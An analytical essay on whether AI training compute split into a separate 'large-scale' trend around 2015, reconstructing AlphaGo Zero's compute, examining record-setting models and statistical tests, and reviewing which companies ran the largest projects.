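Hartigan and Hartigan devised a standard test of this kind, the dip test, in 1985. As *Z-Dip* (2025) describes it, the test starts from the cumulative distribution, the curve that shows what share of the sample lies below each value. The dip is the distance between that curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could have. Researchers judge whether a dip is large by comparing it with the dips in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell from one with two peaks. *Post-clustering difference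 testing* (2022) applies the test to a problem much like this one. It pools the members of two clusters that an algorithm has found and checks whether they form a continuum.

The dip test assumes little about the shape of the data, but it often misses real differences. Two overlapping populations may have no dip between them, and errors of a factor of two in the compute estimates would hide a shallow one. A single peak in the Z-values would therefore not prove that the large-scale models belonged to the same population as the others.

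A mixture model is more sensitive than the dip test. It describes the data as the sum of two bell curves and checks how much better they fit than one. Muratov and Gnedin (2010), in *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters*, used both methods on dense star clusters, which seem to form two groups according to their heavy-element content. They warn that a two-curve fit will always divide the data in two. When they drew 150 random points from a single bell curve, the program reported two groups. So they generated many samples from the best single curve, fitted two curves to each, and recorded how often the fit improved at least as much as it had with the original data. This happened 96% of the time for the 150 random points, but never in 1,000 attempts for 148 real star clusters. The dip test gave only 90% confidence in two peaks for the same 148 clusters, and the 2022 paper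 has just 83 models from the relevant years.

The same paper measures separation with D, the distance between the centres of two groups divided by their typical width. A value above 2 indicates a clean separation. The published fits imply a D of about 2.8 for the regular-scale and large-scale models, but a single bell curve cut at 0.76 gives 2.7. D is therefore meaningful only when the fitting procedure finds the groups itself.

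If a single population is lopsided, two bell curves will usually fit it better than one, as *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015) points out in a study of animal ornaments. Training compute may well be lopsided, since papers become famous for many reasons and only some require a large budget. A mixture test that rejected a single bell curve might therefore be detecting only this lopsidedness, rather than two separate groups of models. Kumar and Manning considered fitting a standard distribution to each year's models but decided against it, partly because it was unclear whether any would fit.

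Testing on new data would avoid choosing a threshold after seeing the results. A researcher could fix the trend line, the scatter and the cut using the models known in February 2022, then count later models near the cut. If 300 new models followed one normal spread, about 21 should fall between 0.54 and 0.76, while a clear division would leave only a handful there. The researcher would also have to keep the entry rules fixed, because Epoch AI's newer cost criterion adds systems mainly at the top.

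Even a convincing second peak would not prove that the large models had a separate cause. Muratov and Gnedin simulated star clusters that all formed by one process, during mergers of gas-rich galaxies. Many of their simulations still produced two peaks, because a few large mergers happened late. Similarly, a few large projects might produce a bump at the top of the compute distribution without any lasting change in how companies chose their budgets.

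### The closest published test

No published test of this kind seems to exist for training compute. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared a single exponential trend for notable models with trends that bend or jump at some date, and found none of the alternatives robustly better. Those comparisons test for a change over time and would not detect two populations growing side by side.

The closest test is one of model size, by several members of the original team. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that many language models since 2020 had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few were in between. They fitted one exponential trend with random scatter to 238 models and used it to simulate the dataset 10,000 times. In each simulation, they measured the widest gap between two groups of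 at least ten models. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one under that trend at about one in 100,000.

That is much stronger evidence of a division than anyone has produced for training compute, but the test had a flaw. It used one growth rate for seven decades, although the same paper found that growth had become about nine times faster in 2018. The simulated data would therefore have differed from the real data with or without a gap. When the team repeated the test within narrower fields, the probability was 2% for language models and 23% for the mixed category containing the other very large models. There were also some models in the gap, such as a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, but the dataset left them out because it included only the largest model from each paper.

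The gap in model size opened with GPT-3 in 2020, more than four years after AlphaGo, so it also doesn't match the 2022 claim about compute. Villalobos and colleagues thought the most likely reason for the gap was that GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so anyone trying to beat it had to start from its size. Another possible reason was the engineering work needed to spread a model of more than 20 billion parameters over several machines. They expected a matching gap in training compute but reported that this was "not true in general", though they found a small one when they looked only at language models. They did not run the simulation on the compute figures. Other researchers could do so with the public dataset, using a separate growth rate for the years after 2010 and measuring each model's distance from the trend.

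## How firm are the compute figures for the first large systems?

Any test on the public dataset has to take its compute figures as given, and those for the earliest large systems are reconstructions. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo describe networks, games and training times but give no compute total, so outsiders had to estimate it. With 83 widely scattered systems, a factor-of-two error in one of them has little effect, though it matters more if that system is one of the few that mark the start of an era.

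### Two ways to estimate

Sevilla and colleagues took their two estimation methods from OpenAI's 2018 analysis. The first counts operations, using as its basic unit the forward pass, in which the network processes one example. Learning from that example takes about as much computation as three forward passes. The second works from chip time and depends on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips reach, which researchers usually have to guess.

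AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second. At 33% utilisation, that comes to 5.0e17 FLOP. Counting the operations instead gives 4.7e17 FLOP.

OpenAI published both calculations for several systems, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

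| System | Counting operations | Chip time | Larger / smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

The two methods agree well, partly because of a judgement about utilisation. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 50% utilisation, and its usual 33% would have given 0.16, about half the counted figure. Both methods also rely on the same paper, so they can agree and still be wrong if someone has misread a number in it. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two to three, which seems about what the methods can achieve when a paper is reasonably complete.

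A good part of that error comes from guessing utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The measured rates it reports range from 25% for GPT-3 to 75% for some small networks on a single chip. Numerical precision also matters, because many chips run several times faster at low precision and papers don't always report which precision they used.

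Chip-time estimates can be much further off if the description of the hardware is ambiguous. Public estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, have ranged from 6e22 to 2.4e24 FLOP. The highest was based on the assumption that 600 agents had each trained for the full 14 days of an early experiment. A later estimate, based on 12 agents and 44 days, was 2e23 FLOP, but it counted each chip as a four-chip board. Correcting this error lowered the estimate to 6e22.

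### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program ran 1,600 simulations before every move. Each simulation followed a line of play to a new position, which the network evaluated before suggesting moves. The team then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, and used the improved network to play the next games.

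Almost all of the network's work is in convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the board. A layer has 256 filters. At each of the 361 points on the board, each filter combines a 3×3 patch from all 256 outputs of the previous layer. With one multiplication and one addition per connection, the whole calculation is:

- one layer: 2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 = 4.26e8 FLOP
- one pass through the network, with 78 such layers and a few small ones: 3.32e10 FLOP
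- one move, with 1,600 passes: 5.3e13 FLOP
- one game of 200 moves: 1.06e16 FLOP
- 29 million games: 3.1e23 FLOP

Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists 3.41e23, about a tenth more.

The network's size is the firmest input. The main text of the paper describes 40 residual blocks, while the methods section describes one convolutional layer followed by 39 residual blocks of two layers each. The second version matches the paper's own count of 79 layers. It also gives 46,400,244 weights, exactly the number in Epoch AI's table. (The shortcut for language models, two operations per parameter, would make a pass about 360 times too cheap, because a convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every point on the board.)

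The paper also gives the 29 million games and the 1,600 simulations, but not the 200 moves a game. Epoch AI took that figure from statistics on Go games, according to the notes in its table, and used 211 in a second calculation. AlphaGo Zero's own games may have been longer, because its designers switched off resignation in a tenth of them and let these run to the end, up to a limit of 722 moves. If all of those games had reached the limit and the rest had averaged 200 moves, the overall average would have been 252 and the total 3.9e23.

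Two other features of the search make the total smaller. After each move, the program kept the part of the search tree that was still relevant, along with its statistics. If the 1,600 simulations included visits kept from the previous move, each new move needed fewer passes. The 40-day run also had a transposition table, which lets a program recognise a position it has already reached by a different order of moves. Silver and colleagues don't report how much work either feature saved. A saving of one third would reduce the total to 2.1e23.

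A smaller correction in the opposite direction raises the estimate by about 4%. The team tested the network after every 1,000 training steps by playing 400 games, which adds 1.24 million games over 3.1 million steps. These test games took more than 1e22 FLOP, which is more than any system before 2017 is thought to have used in total.

The chip-time method can't provide an independent total, because the paper doesn't give the number of chips used to play the training games, but it can show whether the count is plausible. The paper gives a search time of about 0.4 seconds, so the count implies 1.3e14 operations a second. The chip named in Epoch AI's table, Google's first TPU, had a peak of 9.2e13, so one chip would have been too slow. Four, the number the program used in matches, would have run at 36% of their peak, an ordinary rate. In the table's notes, Epoch AI instead assumes 0.8 seconds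 a move, perhaps because the 40-block network was twice as deep as the one in an earlier run. That would halve the utilisation.

If the games did run on that chip, most of the operations counted as FLOP for AlphaGo Zero were integer operations, since the first TPU did its main arithmetic on 8-bit integers. Epoch AI counts integer operations as FLOP without adjusting for precision. That convention is reasonable, but an operation in this run would have been less demanding to compute than one in most of the runs it is compared with.

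A range of 2e23 to 4e23 FLOP seems fair for the larger AlphaGo Zero run, which is narrow for a figure reconstructed from a paper. DeepMind also trained a smaller AlphaGo Zero, with about half as many layers, for three days on 4.9 million games. That program had already won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol. The same calculation gives 2.5e22 FLOP for the smaller run, a twelfth of the larger one, so confusing the two would cause an error greater than the usual margin.

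### Who held the record after 2017?

*Compute-intensive models* gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14e23 FLOP. In the calculation above, AlphaGo Zero's total is the same if its games averaged 204 moves. It is slightly lower than GPT-3's if they averaged 200 moves, and slightly higher with the 211 in Epoch AI's notes.

Other estimates differ by more. Sevilla and colleagues cite Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at 2.1e23 FLOP. OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Multiplying its two AlexNet estimates by 300,000 gives only 1.4e23 to 1.5e23 FLOP. All of these estimates are within a factor of 2.5 of one another, which is close agreement by the standards of the field.

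The two sets of figures disagree about whether GPT-3 ever held the record for training compute. In Epoch AI's table, it never did. AlphaGo Zero held the record from October 2017 until August 2021, when the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model trained with 3.7e23 FLOP. On Lyzhov's figures, GPT-3 had passed AlphaGo Zero by May 2020. Whether a list of record-setting models includes GPT-3, probably the best-known model of its time, therefore depends on a difference of a few moves in the assumed length of an average Go game. It is safer to say that no model clearly exceeded AlphaGo Zero for well over two years. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* gives Google's chatbot Meena, published in 2020, as the next model trained at a similar scale.

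### Learning and making the data

Only a tiny part of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into changing the network's weights. The team updated them 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time, and each position cost the equivalent of three forward passes:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.32e10 = 6.3e20 FLOP

Self-play took about 490 times as much compute as training the network on the resulting positions. Generating a position took 1,600 passes through the network, while learning from it took three. The run produced 5.8 billion positions and used 6.3 billion in training, so the network saw each position about once on average.

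The learning figure of 6.3e20 FLOP is quite secure. It can be checked with the chip-time method, because Silver and colleagues report that 64 graphics chips did the updates. Over 40 days, the figure works out to 2.9 trillion operations a second per chip. OpenAI gives peak speeds of 5 to 10 trillion for the chips used in large projects from 2014 to 2016, so the implied utilisation is between 29% and 57%.

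Critics have objected that AlexNet's compute figure covers only learning, while the figures for AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero also include generating the data. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had taken and labelled, and its figure excludes that work. If only learning is counted, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,300 times as much compute as AlexNet, not 650,000 times as in the count above. Over the five years between the two systems, that increase implies a doubling time of about six months, the same as the regular-scale trend.

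The usual reply is that DeepMind had to do this arithmetic either way. The search also improved the training examples, because the 1,600 simulations produced better moves than the network's own first guesses, and the network improved by learning to imitate them. It would have had much less to learn from its own unaided moves.

The 2022 hypothesis is about how much computation companies were willing to put into one project, so total compute is the better measure for testing it. The total is a poor guide to how much a network has learned. GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero have nearly the same total, but GPT-3's learning compute was about 500 times larger because almost all of its compute went into learning from existing text. Counting only learning compute would also take AlphaGo Zero out of the large-scale category. The threshold in October 2017 was a little over 1e21 FLOP, based on a rough estimate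 that a large-scale system needed 14 times the typical compute of its day. AlphaGo Zero's learning compute was about half that threshold.

Another case, outside games, is Neural Architecture Search, Google's automated search for better network designs. OpenAI's figure for it covers the training of 12,800 candidate networks, which together took 1.9e21 FLOP, while a single candidate took 1.5e17. Compute figures normally leave out trial runs, but OpenAI included these because the trials were the project. This is defensible, but it gives a company that automated its trial runs a much higher figure than one whose staff launched the same runs by hand.

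### Google's translation system

Before the big AlphaGo runs of 2017, the record for training compute probably belonged to Google's Neural Machine Translation system (GNMT), announced in 2016. OpenAI's estimate for GNMT starts from a nine-day run on 96 K80 graphics chips. At a peak of 8.5 trillion operations a second per chip and 33% utilisation, that run took 2.1e20 FLOP.

OpenAI then multiplied this by the square root of 1,000, about 32, because the production model was trained on far more data. It had 100 to 1,000 times as many examples but went through them once instead of ten times, so it needed between 10 and 100 times as much compute. The geometric mean of 10 and 100 is 32. The result was 79 petaflop/s-days, or 6.9e21 FLOP. (The published inputs actually give 6.6e21, a trivial difference.)

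About 97% of the estimate comes from the multiplier, and OpenAI's reasoning allows anything from 2e21 to 2e22 FLOP. The calculation also assumes that the production model was no larger than the one in the measured run. This uncertainty is tolerable in a forecast of the general trend, but it makes the estimate weak evidence that a new class of projects existed in 2016, because the measured run was at most a borderline case. It fell below the threshold of 14 times typical compute, which was roughly 3.5e20 FLOP in late 2016. But even the smallest multiplier, 10, would put GNMT well above that threshold, so its classification as a large-scale system is more certain than its compute figure.

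The 2022 dataset very probably used OpenAI's figure of 6.9e21 FLOP for the largest system before AlphaGo Master. In that dataset, AlphaGo Master had 22 times the compute of any earlier system, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. Dividing AlphaGo Zero's 3.4e23 FLOP by both factors gives just under 8e21 for the previous record, which is close to OpenAI's figure. The next largest of OpenAI's worked examples from that period, the architecture search, is below 3e21, so it is a much worse match.

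### The other versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind named the early versions of AlphaGo after their opponents. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017.

| System | Basis for an estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Number of updates, upper limit on network size | about 1e20 |
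| AlphaGo Lee | Network size, "several months" of training | unknown, below 1e23 |
| AlphaGo Master | Similarity to AlphaGo Zero | about 1.7e23 in the 2022 dataset |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | Full count | 2.5e22 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Full count | 3.1e23 |
| AlphaZero (Go) | Partial count | about 5e22 |

AlphaGo Fan had two networks, one that suggested moves and one that judged positions. DeepMind trained the first on 340 million batches of 16 positions from human games and the second on 50 million batches of 32 positions, about 7 billion positions in total. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Lee's networks were larger, with 12 layers of 256 filters, so a pass through one of them took about 5.1e9 FLOP. If we use that figure as the upper limit for a pass through AlphaGo Fan's networks, their learning took at most 1.1e20 FLOP. Self-play added little because the network chose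 its moves without a search. Even 30 million games of 200 moves would have taken 3e19 FLOP.

This is well below the 4e21 FLOP at which the large-scale trend line begins, and close to the late-2015 threshold for a large-scale system, also about 1e20. AlphaGo's value in the 2022 dataset seems to have been somewhat higher. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to the seven large-scale systems from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero. They give its starting point as 2e17 FLOP, which must be a mistake, because a three-month doubling time and an end point of 3e23 imply a start of about 6e20.

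The later versions used so much more compute largely because DeepMind put the search into training. AlphaGo Fan needed one pass through its network for each move of self-play, while AlphaGo Zero needed 1,600. AlphaGo Lee was an intermediate step. DeepMind trained its position-judging network on fast games played by the full program and repeated the process several times. This favours OpenAI's technical explanation for the jump.

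There is no game count for AlphaGo Lee, and the paper gives its training time only as several months. The often-quoted hardware figures, 176 graphics chips for AlphaGo Fan and 48 TPUs for AlphaGo Lee, describe the machines that played the matches, so they can't be used to work out training compute.

AlphaGo Master's figure is the most worrying, because it is one of the two highest points in the early part of the large-scale trend. Silver and colleagues write that it had the same network design, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but began with human games and used some hand-designed features. They don't say how many games it trained on or how many layers it had. Reaching 1.7e23 FLOP would have taken about 16 million games with the 40-block network, or 33 million with a network half as deep. The number of networks is also in doubt. In May 2017, Okun reported from a Go summit in Wuzhen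 that David Silver, the project's lead researcher, had spoken of two networks trained on self-play games, whereas AlphaGo Zero has only one. Running two networks of the same size would double the compute needed to evaluate a position.

AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017 and also learned chess and shogi, used 800 simulations a move. The table's estimate for its Go version assumes the smaller of the two AlphaGo Zero networks and 20 million games of 200 moves. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the 40-day AlphaGo Zero run would still have used several times as much compute.

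Epoch AI now grades the records in its database. It expects a "Confident" record to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30, each with 90% probability. In November 2025, *Compute-intensive models* listed GPT-3 as Confident and AlphaGo Zero without a grade. By the published criteria, the AlphaGo Zero count should be graded Confident. AlphaGo Lee would be Speculative, since Epoch AI gives "months" of training time as an example of information too vague to support a precise figure. AlphaGo Master would fall between the two, depending on how much one trusts its resemblance to AlphaGo Zero.

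The 2022 bootstrap allowed each system's compute figure to be off by at most a factor of two, which is about right for AlphaGo Zero but too little for AlphaGo Master. It also varied the two figures independently. If the AlphaGo Master figure was inferred from AlphaGo Zero, as the lack of other information suggests, an error in the AlphaGo Zero figure would move the two highest early points up or down together.

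## How much of the trend rests on AlphaGo?

The change in 2015 looks sharpest among the record-setting models, those that used more training compute than any earlier model. Sevilla and colleagues fitted one line to the records before AlphaGo and another to the records from AlphaGo onwards. The first line ends at 3e18 FLOP and the second starts at 4e21, about 1,300 times higher. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the second line starts at 1e21, about 300 times higher.

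The list of records is better evidence of a change than the grouping by Z-value, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Adding small systems or later models to the dataset can change a model's Z-value, but not whether it set a record, which depends only on the models before it. The records are also dated, so they can show when a change happened.

If a trend includes only record-setting models, a single ambitious project can set several records in a row and thereby exclude every smaller model that follows. Sevilla and colleagues therefore caution against fitting lines to records. They expect outliers to dominate such fits, which would reflect expensive attempts to beat the state of the art more than the general growth of compute.

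### The jump in the lines and the jump in the models

The individual records, with the compute figures from the 2022 dataset, look less dramatic than the lines.

| Record-setting model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's image classifier (MSRA) | January 2015 | 2.4e19 | 2.8 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3.8e20 | 16 |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | 1.9e21 | 5 |
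| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.9e21 | 3.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 1.5e23 | 22 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 3.4e23 | 2.3 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 2021 | 3.7e23 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | about 1.4e24 | about 4 |

AlphaGo Fan was 16 times larger than the model before it, Microsoft's classifier, and no model was 300 times larger than the one before it. Records had been doubling every 7.2 months, which would have given growth of 2.3x in the nine months between the two models, so AlphaGo Fan was about seven times larger than the old pace would have produced.

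The fitted lines exaggerate the step at both ends. The earlier line finishes at an eighth of the compute of Microsoft's classifier, the last record it covers. The later line starts at ten times the compute of AlphaGo Fan, because the huge AlphaGo runs of 2017 pull up its left-hand end. (The figure of 3e18 may also be too low. A line that starts at 6e16 in September 2010 and doubles every 7.2 months reaches about 8e18 by January 2015.)

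Even the factor of seven depends on a doubtful figure for AlphaGo Fan's compute. The operation count suggests about 1e20 FLOP, which would be four times the previous record and less than twice what growth at the old pace would have produced. The figure for AlphaGo Lee is even less reliable.

The records are poor evidence of a break in October 2015, but they rose steeply over the next two years. Between January 2015 and October 2017, the record grew about 14,000-fold. Five models account for this growth, and four of them were versions of AlphaGo.

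### Fits with and without the two largest versions

Sevilla and colleagues fitted the records of 2016 to 2022 twice.

| Records, 2016 to 2022 | Models | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 4e21 to 1e24 | 8.5 months | 0.66 |
| Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 9 | 1e21 to 1e24 | 7.5 months | 0.93 |

Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero increases the number of record-setting models, because four later systems then set records: AlphaZero, Nvidia's language model Megatron-BERT, AlphaStar and GPT-3. These four fill a gap of almost four years in the data.

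Removing the pair changes the doubling time little but improves the fit a great deal. Some of that improvement is automatic, because records can only go up, and a list of rising numbers will usually lie fairly close to a line without the two furthest from it. The interval for the doubling time also shrinks. With the pair, it runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months. Without them, the lower limit is 6.1 months, and the printed upper limit of 7.1 must be a misprint because it is below the median of 7.6. The corresponding limit on the slope, 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, suggests an upper limit closer to 12 months.

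The paper's text describes the trend with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included as "noticeably slower, with a one-year doubling time", but this table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months. The table seems to be right. A new fit to the seven records listed above from AlphaGo Fan onwards gives a doubling time of 8.4 months and an R² of 0.65, almost exactly the published values. The one-year figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

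The hypothesis holds that the large-scale models grew at their own, slower pace. Among record-setting models, the doubling time was 7.2 months before AlphaGo and 7.5 or 8.5 months afterwards, and the intervals around these estimates are wide. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the records grew equally fast before and after September 2015. On this evidence, the records shifted to a different level while growing at the same rate.

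### Are the two models off the trend?

Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter on an online forum pointed out how much of the large-scale trend came from AlphaGo, citing the 22-fold jump to AlphaGo Master and the almost four years that AlphaGo Zero held the record. By the end of 2021, five language models, and no other kind of model, had passed AlphaGo Zero. The commenter thought the two Go programs were off-trend even among large-scale models, because DeepMind had been more willing to devote compute to them than anyone had been for any other model.

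The commenter also noticed that the pair's effect on a fitted line depends on when the line is drawn. In 2018 the two models were at the right-hand end of OpenAI's graph, where they made growth look steeper. By 2022 they were in the first half of the large-scale era, where high points make a line flatter. They could therefore have contributed to both the very fast trend of 2018 and the slow one of 2022.

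Sevilla replied that he was "personally sympathetic" to the view that the two were off-trend. He reported that including them in the fit to the large-scale group didn't change the median slope but made it much noisier. That is a fair defence of the growth rate, but it doesn't help much with the start of the era, for which these two are the most conspicuous examples.

The published fits also depend on the wider AlphaGo family. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.0 months for large-scale models from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero, and 8.7 months for those from AlphaZero onwards. A single line through the whole period gives 10.7 months, slower than either part, because compute drops thirtyfold between the two separate lines. The first ends at 3e23 FLOP in December 2017 and the second starts at 1e22. The typical large project of 2018 and 2019 was thus far smaller than the AlphaGo runs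 that supposedly began the trend.

Go may be a bad guide to anything else. When the team fitted a separate trend for each field, the vision and language trends were fairly regular, with doubling times of 6.0 and 4.8 months. For 13 game-playing systems, the slope could be anything from zero to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, and the team concluded that games had no consistent trend.

### Epoch AI's decision in 2024

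When Epoch AI updated its figures for frontier models in May 2024, it left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred trend. It described them as "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because they played games and used most of their training compute to generate data by simulation. It also found that these two models alone could distort the frontier trend, making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

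Without the pair, frontier compute has grown 4.2x a year since about 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. With them, the rate is 3.3x, with an interval of 2.8 to 4.1. The intervals overlap, but over five years the central rates compound to about 1,300x and 390x. If the fitted trend may also jump at the break, Epoch AI gets closer rates, 4.8x without the pair and 4.4x with them. Over the whole period from 2010 to 2024, growth is 5.3x a year either way. But a straight line predicts the frontier models better without the pair, with the average squared error on models held back from the fit falling from 0.74 to 0.53.

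Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero seems right for forecasting, because two Go programs from 2017 shouldn't determine the growth rate used to plan for the language models of 2027. But the stated reason for excluding them would also exclude other models. AlphaZero and AlphaStar also played games and generated their own data, yet both are among the nine records in the 2022 fit that omits the pair. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero differ from the other models mainly because they are so far above everything else.

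That is a problem for the 2022 hypothesis, which explained the large-scale models by some companies' willingness to pay far more than usual for a flagship project. No early project fits that description better than AlphaGo Zero. A supporter can keep the two AlphaGo models as the clearest examples of the new class and accept that the next models of that size came more than two years later, or exclude them as outliers, which gives a tidier trend but loses its most impressive early models. It isn't consistent to count them when dating the era and drop them when measuring its growth.

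### What remains of a 2015 start?

Excluding the AlphaGo family, training compute for the largest systems barely grew in 2015. The largest in January was Microsoft's classifier at 2.4e19 FLOP, and the largest in December was Baidu's Deep Speech 2 at 2.6e19 FLOP.

AlphaGo Fan barely qualifies as large-scale. Compared with systems in the dataset from two years on either side, it has a Z-value of about 0.8, just above the cut-off of 0.76. This test is stricter than the rough threshold of 1e20 FLOP derived from the trend line, partly because the window includes AlphaGo Master, which raises the average. If AlphaGo Fan used only 1e20 FLOP, its Z-value would be about 0.45, and it would no longer count as the first system of the large-scale era.

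The team counted seven large-scale systems up to December 2017. Five were versions of AlphaGo, counting AlphaZero as one, and the sixth was GNMT. The seventh was very probably Google's Neural Architecture Search, the next largest in the dataset.

Outside the AlphaGo family, only four systems from 2016 to 2018 used more than 1e21 FLOP. The table compares them with the old record trend, continued from Microsoft's classifier at a doubling time of 7.2 months. GNMT appears twice because it has two very different estimates.

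| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the old record trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, production model | September 2016 | 6.9e21 | 40 |
| GNMT, benchmark model | September 2016 | 1.4e20 | 0.8 |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 2.2e21 | 11 |
| Libratus (poker) | January 2017 | 1.1e21 | 5 |
| BigGAN-deep (image generation) | September 2018 | 3.0e21 | 1.7 |

The lower GNMT figure comes from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list that tracks how little compute newer networks need to match older ones. It gives GNMT 1,620 teraflop/s-days for its result on a standard English-to-French test. The higher figure is 49 times as large. OpenAI scaled it up by a guessed factor of 32 to represent the system Google put into service. The two figures need not conflict, since they describe different training runs. But the benchmark run falls on the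 old record trend, so GNMT is evidence of a jump only if one accepts the guessed factor.

Neural Architecture Search is then the strongest remaining case, at 11 times the old trend, though its total comes from training 12,800 small networks. The team listed both it and Libratus as doubtful cases. BigGAN-deep was probably not large-scale by the 2022 rule, because typical compute had risen so much by late 2018 that the threshold was somewhere between 4e21 and 7e21 FLOP.

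Below these four were several systems of intermediate size: OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot at 6.0e20 FLOP, and two image classifiers, one trained by Google on 300 million images at 4.8e20 and AmoebaNet-A at 3.9e20. Google's Xception probably belongs with them. At least one version of the dataset lists it at 4.4e19, but OpenAI calculated 5.0 petaflop/s-days, or 4.3e20 FLOP, from 60 chips running for 30 days. The lower figure looks like a misplaced decimal point. With these systems included, the step from ordinary models to large ones looks more gradual than it does from the AlphaGo points alone.

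In 2018 OpenAI thought that many other applications at AlphaGo Zero's scale had become possible and might already be running inside companies' products. If so, companies did not disclose them publicly. Epoch AI had found 81 models above 1e23 FLOP by early 2024. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first two, and the only ones built to play games. Outside the AlphaGo family, no system in the 2022 dataset passed even GNMT's higher figure before mid-2019.

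Other developers eventually trained models well above the old record trend. GPT-3, in May 2020, used about 26 times as much compute as that trend predicted, which might suggest that a large-scale era began around 2019 or 2020. But the old trend is based on only seven models, and its doubling time could be anywhere from 3.1 to 11.9 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, GPT-3 would be exactly on the trend.

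## Who ran the large projects, and did their budgets jump?

Until 2019, every system that clearly belongs in the large-scale group came from Google or DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014. Sevilla and colleagues make a broader claim, that large corporations trained these models and that from 2016 companies were willing to spend far more on some projects than earlier trends suggested. To check this, we need to know how many companies took part, and whether they spent more money or only found a use for more chips.

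### Google first, others from 2019

The team marked the large-scale models in red on a plot but did not list them, so the table below is a reconstruction. It includes the systems whose compute puts them clearly in the group and, marked with a question mark, the 13 systems that the team thought could go on either side. It may miss two or three members.

| Year | Google and DeepMind | Other companies | Universities |
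|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | | |
| 2016 | AlphaGo Lee, GNMT, Neural Architecture Search? | | |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | | Libratus? (Carnegie Mellon) |
| 2018 | | | |
| 2019 | AlphaStar, T5-11B, T5-3B? | Megatron-BERT (Nvidia), Megatron-LM? (Nvidia), OpenAI Five? (OpenAI) | |
| 2020 | Meena, GShard (dense)? | GPT-3 (OpenAI), iGPT-XL? (OpenAI), Turing NLG? (Microsoft) | |
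| 2021 to January 2022 | Gopher, LaMDA, Switch? | Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs), Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia), Yuan 1.0 (Inspur), DALL-E? (OpenAI), PanGu-α? (Huawei), HyperCLOVA? (Naver) | ProtT5-XXL? (Technical University of Munich) |

The first clear case of a large project outside Google is Megatron-BERT, which Nvidia published in September 2019, almost four years after AlphaGo Fan. Google's lead lasted even longer among the very largest models, because the next model on AlphaGo Zero's scale in Epoch AI's data was Google's Meena, in 2020.

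In their summary for general readers, Sevilla and colleagues link the split to a shift towards major projects at large corporations "such as DeepMind and OpenAI". That is accurate for DeepMind in 2016, but OpenAI has no entry before 2019, and its first clear one is GPT-3. Microsoft and Baidu both trained well-known systems in 2015 and had the money for larger ones, yet Baidu doesn't appear and Microsoft appears only in 2020. Some companies may have run large projects in secret, but on the public record the change of 2015–16 happened at one company. It could fairly be called industry-wide by around 2020 or 2021, when companies in the United States, China, South Korea and Israel were all training models of this kind.

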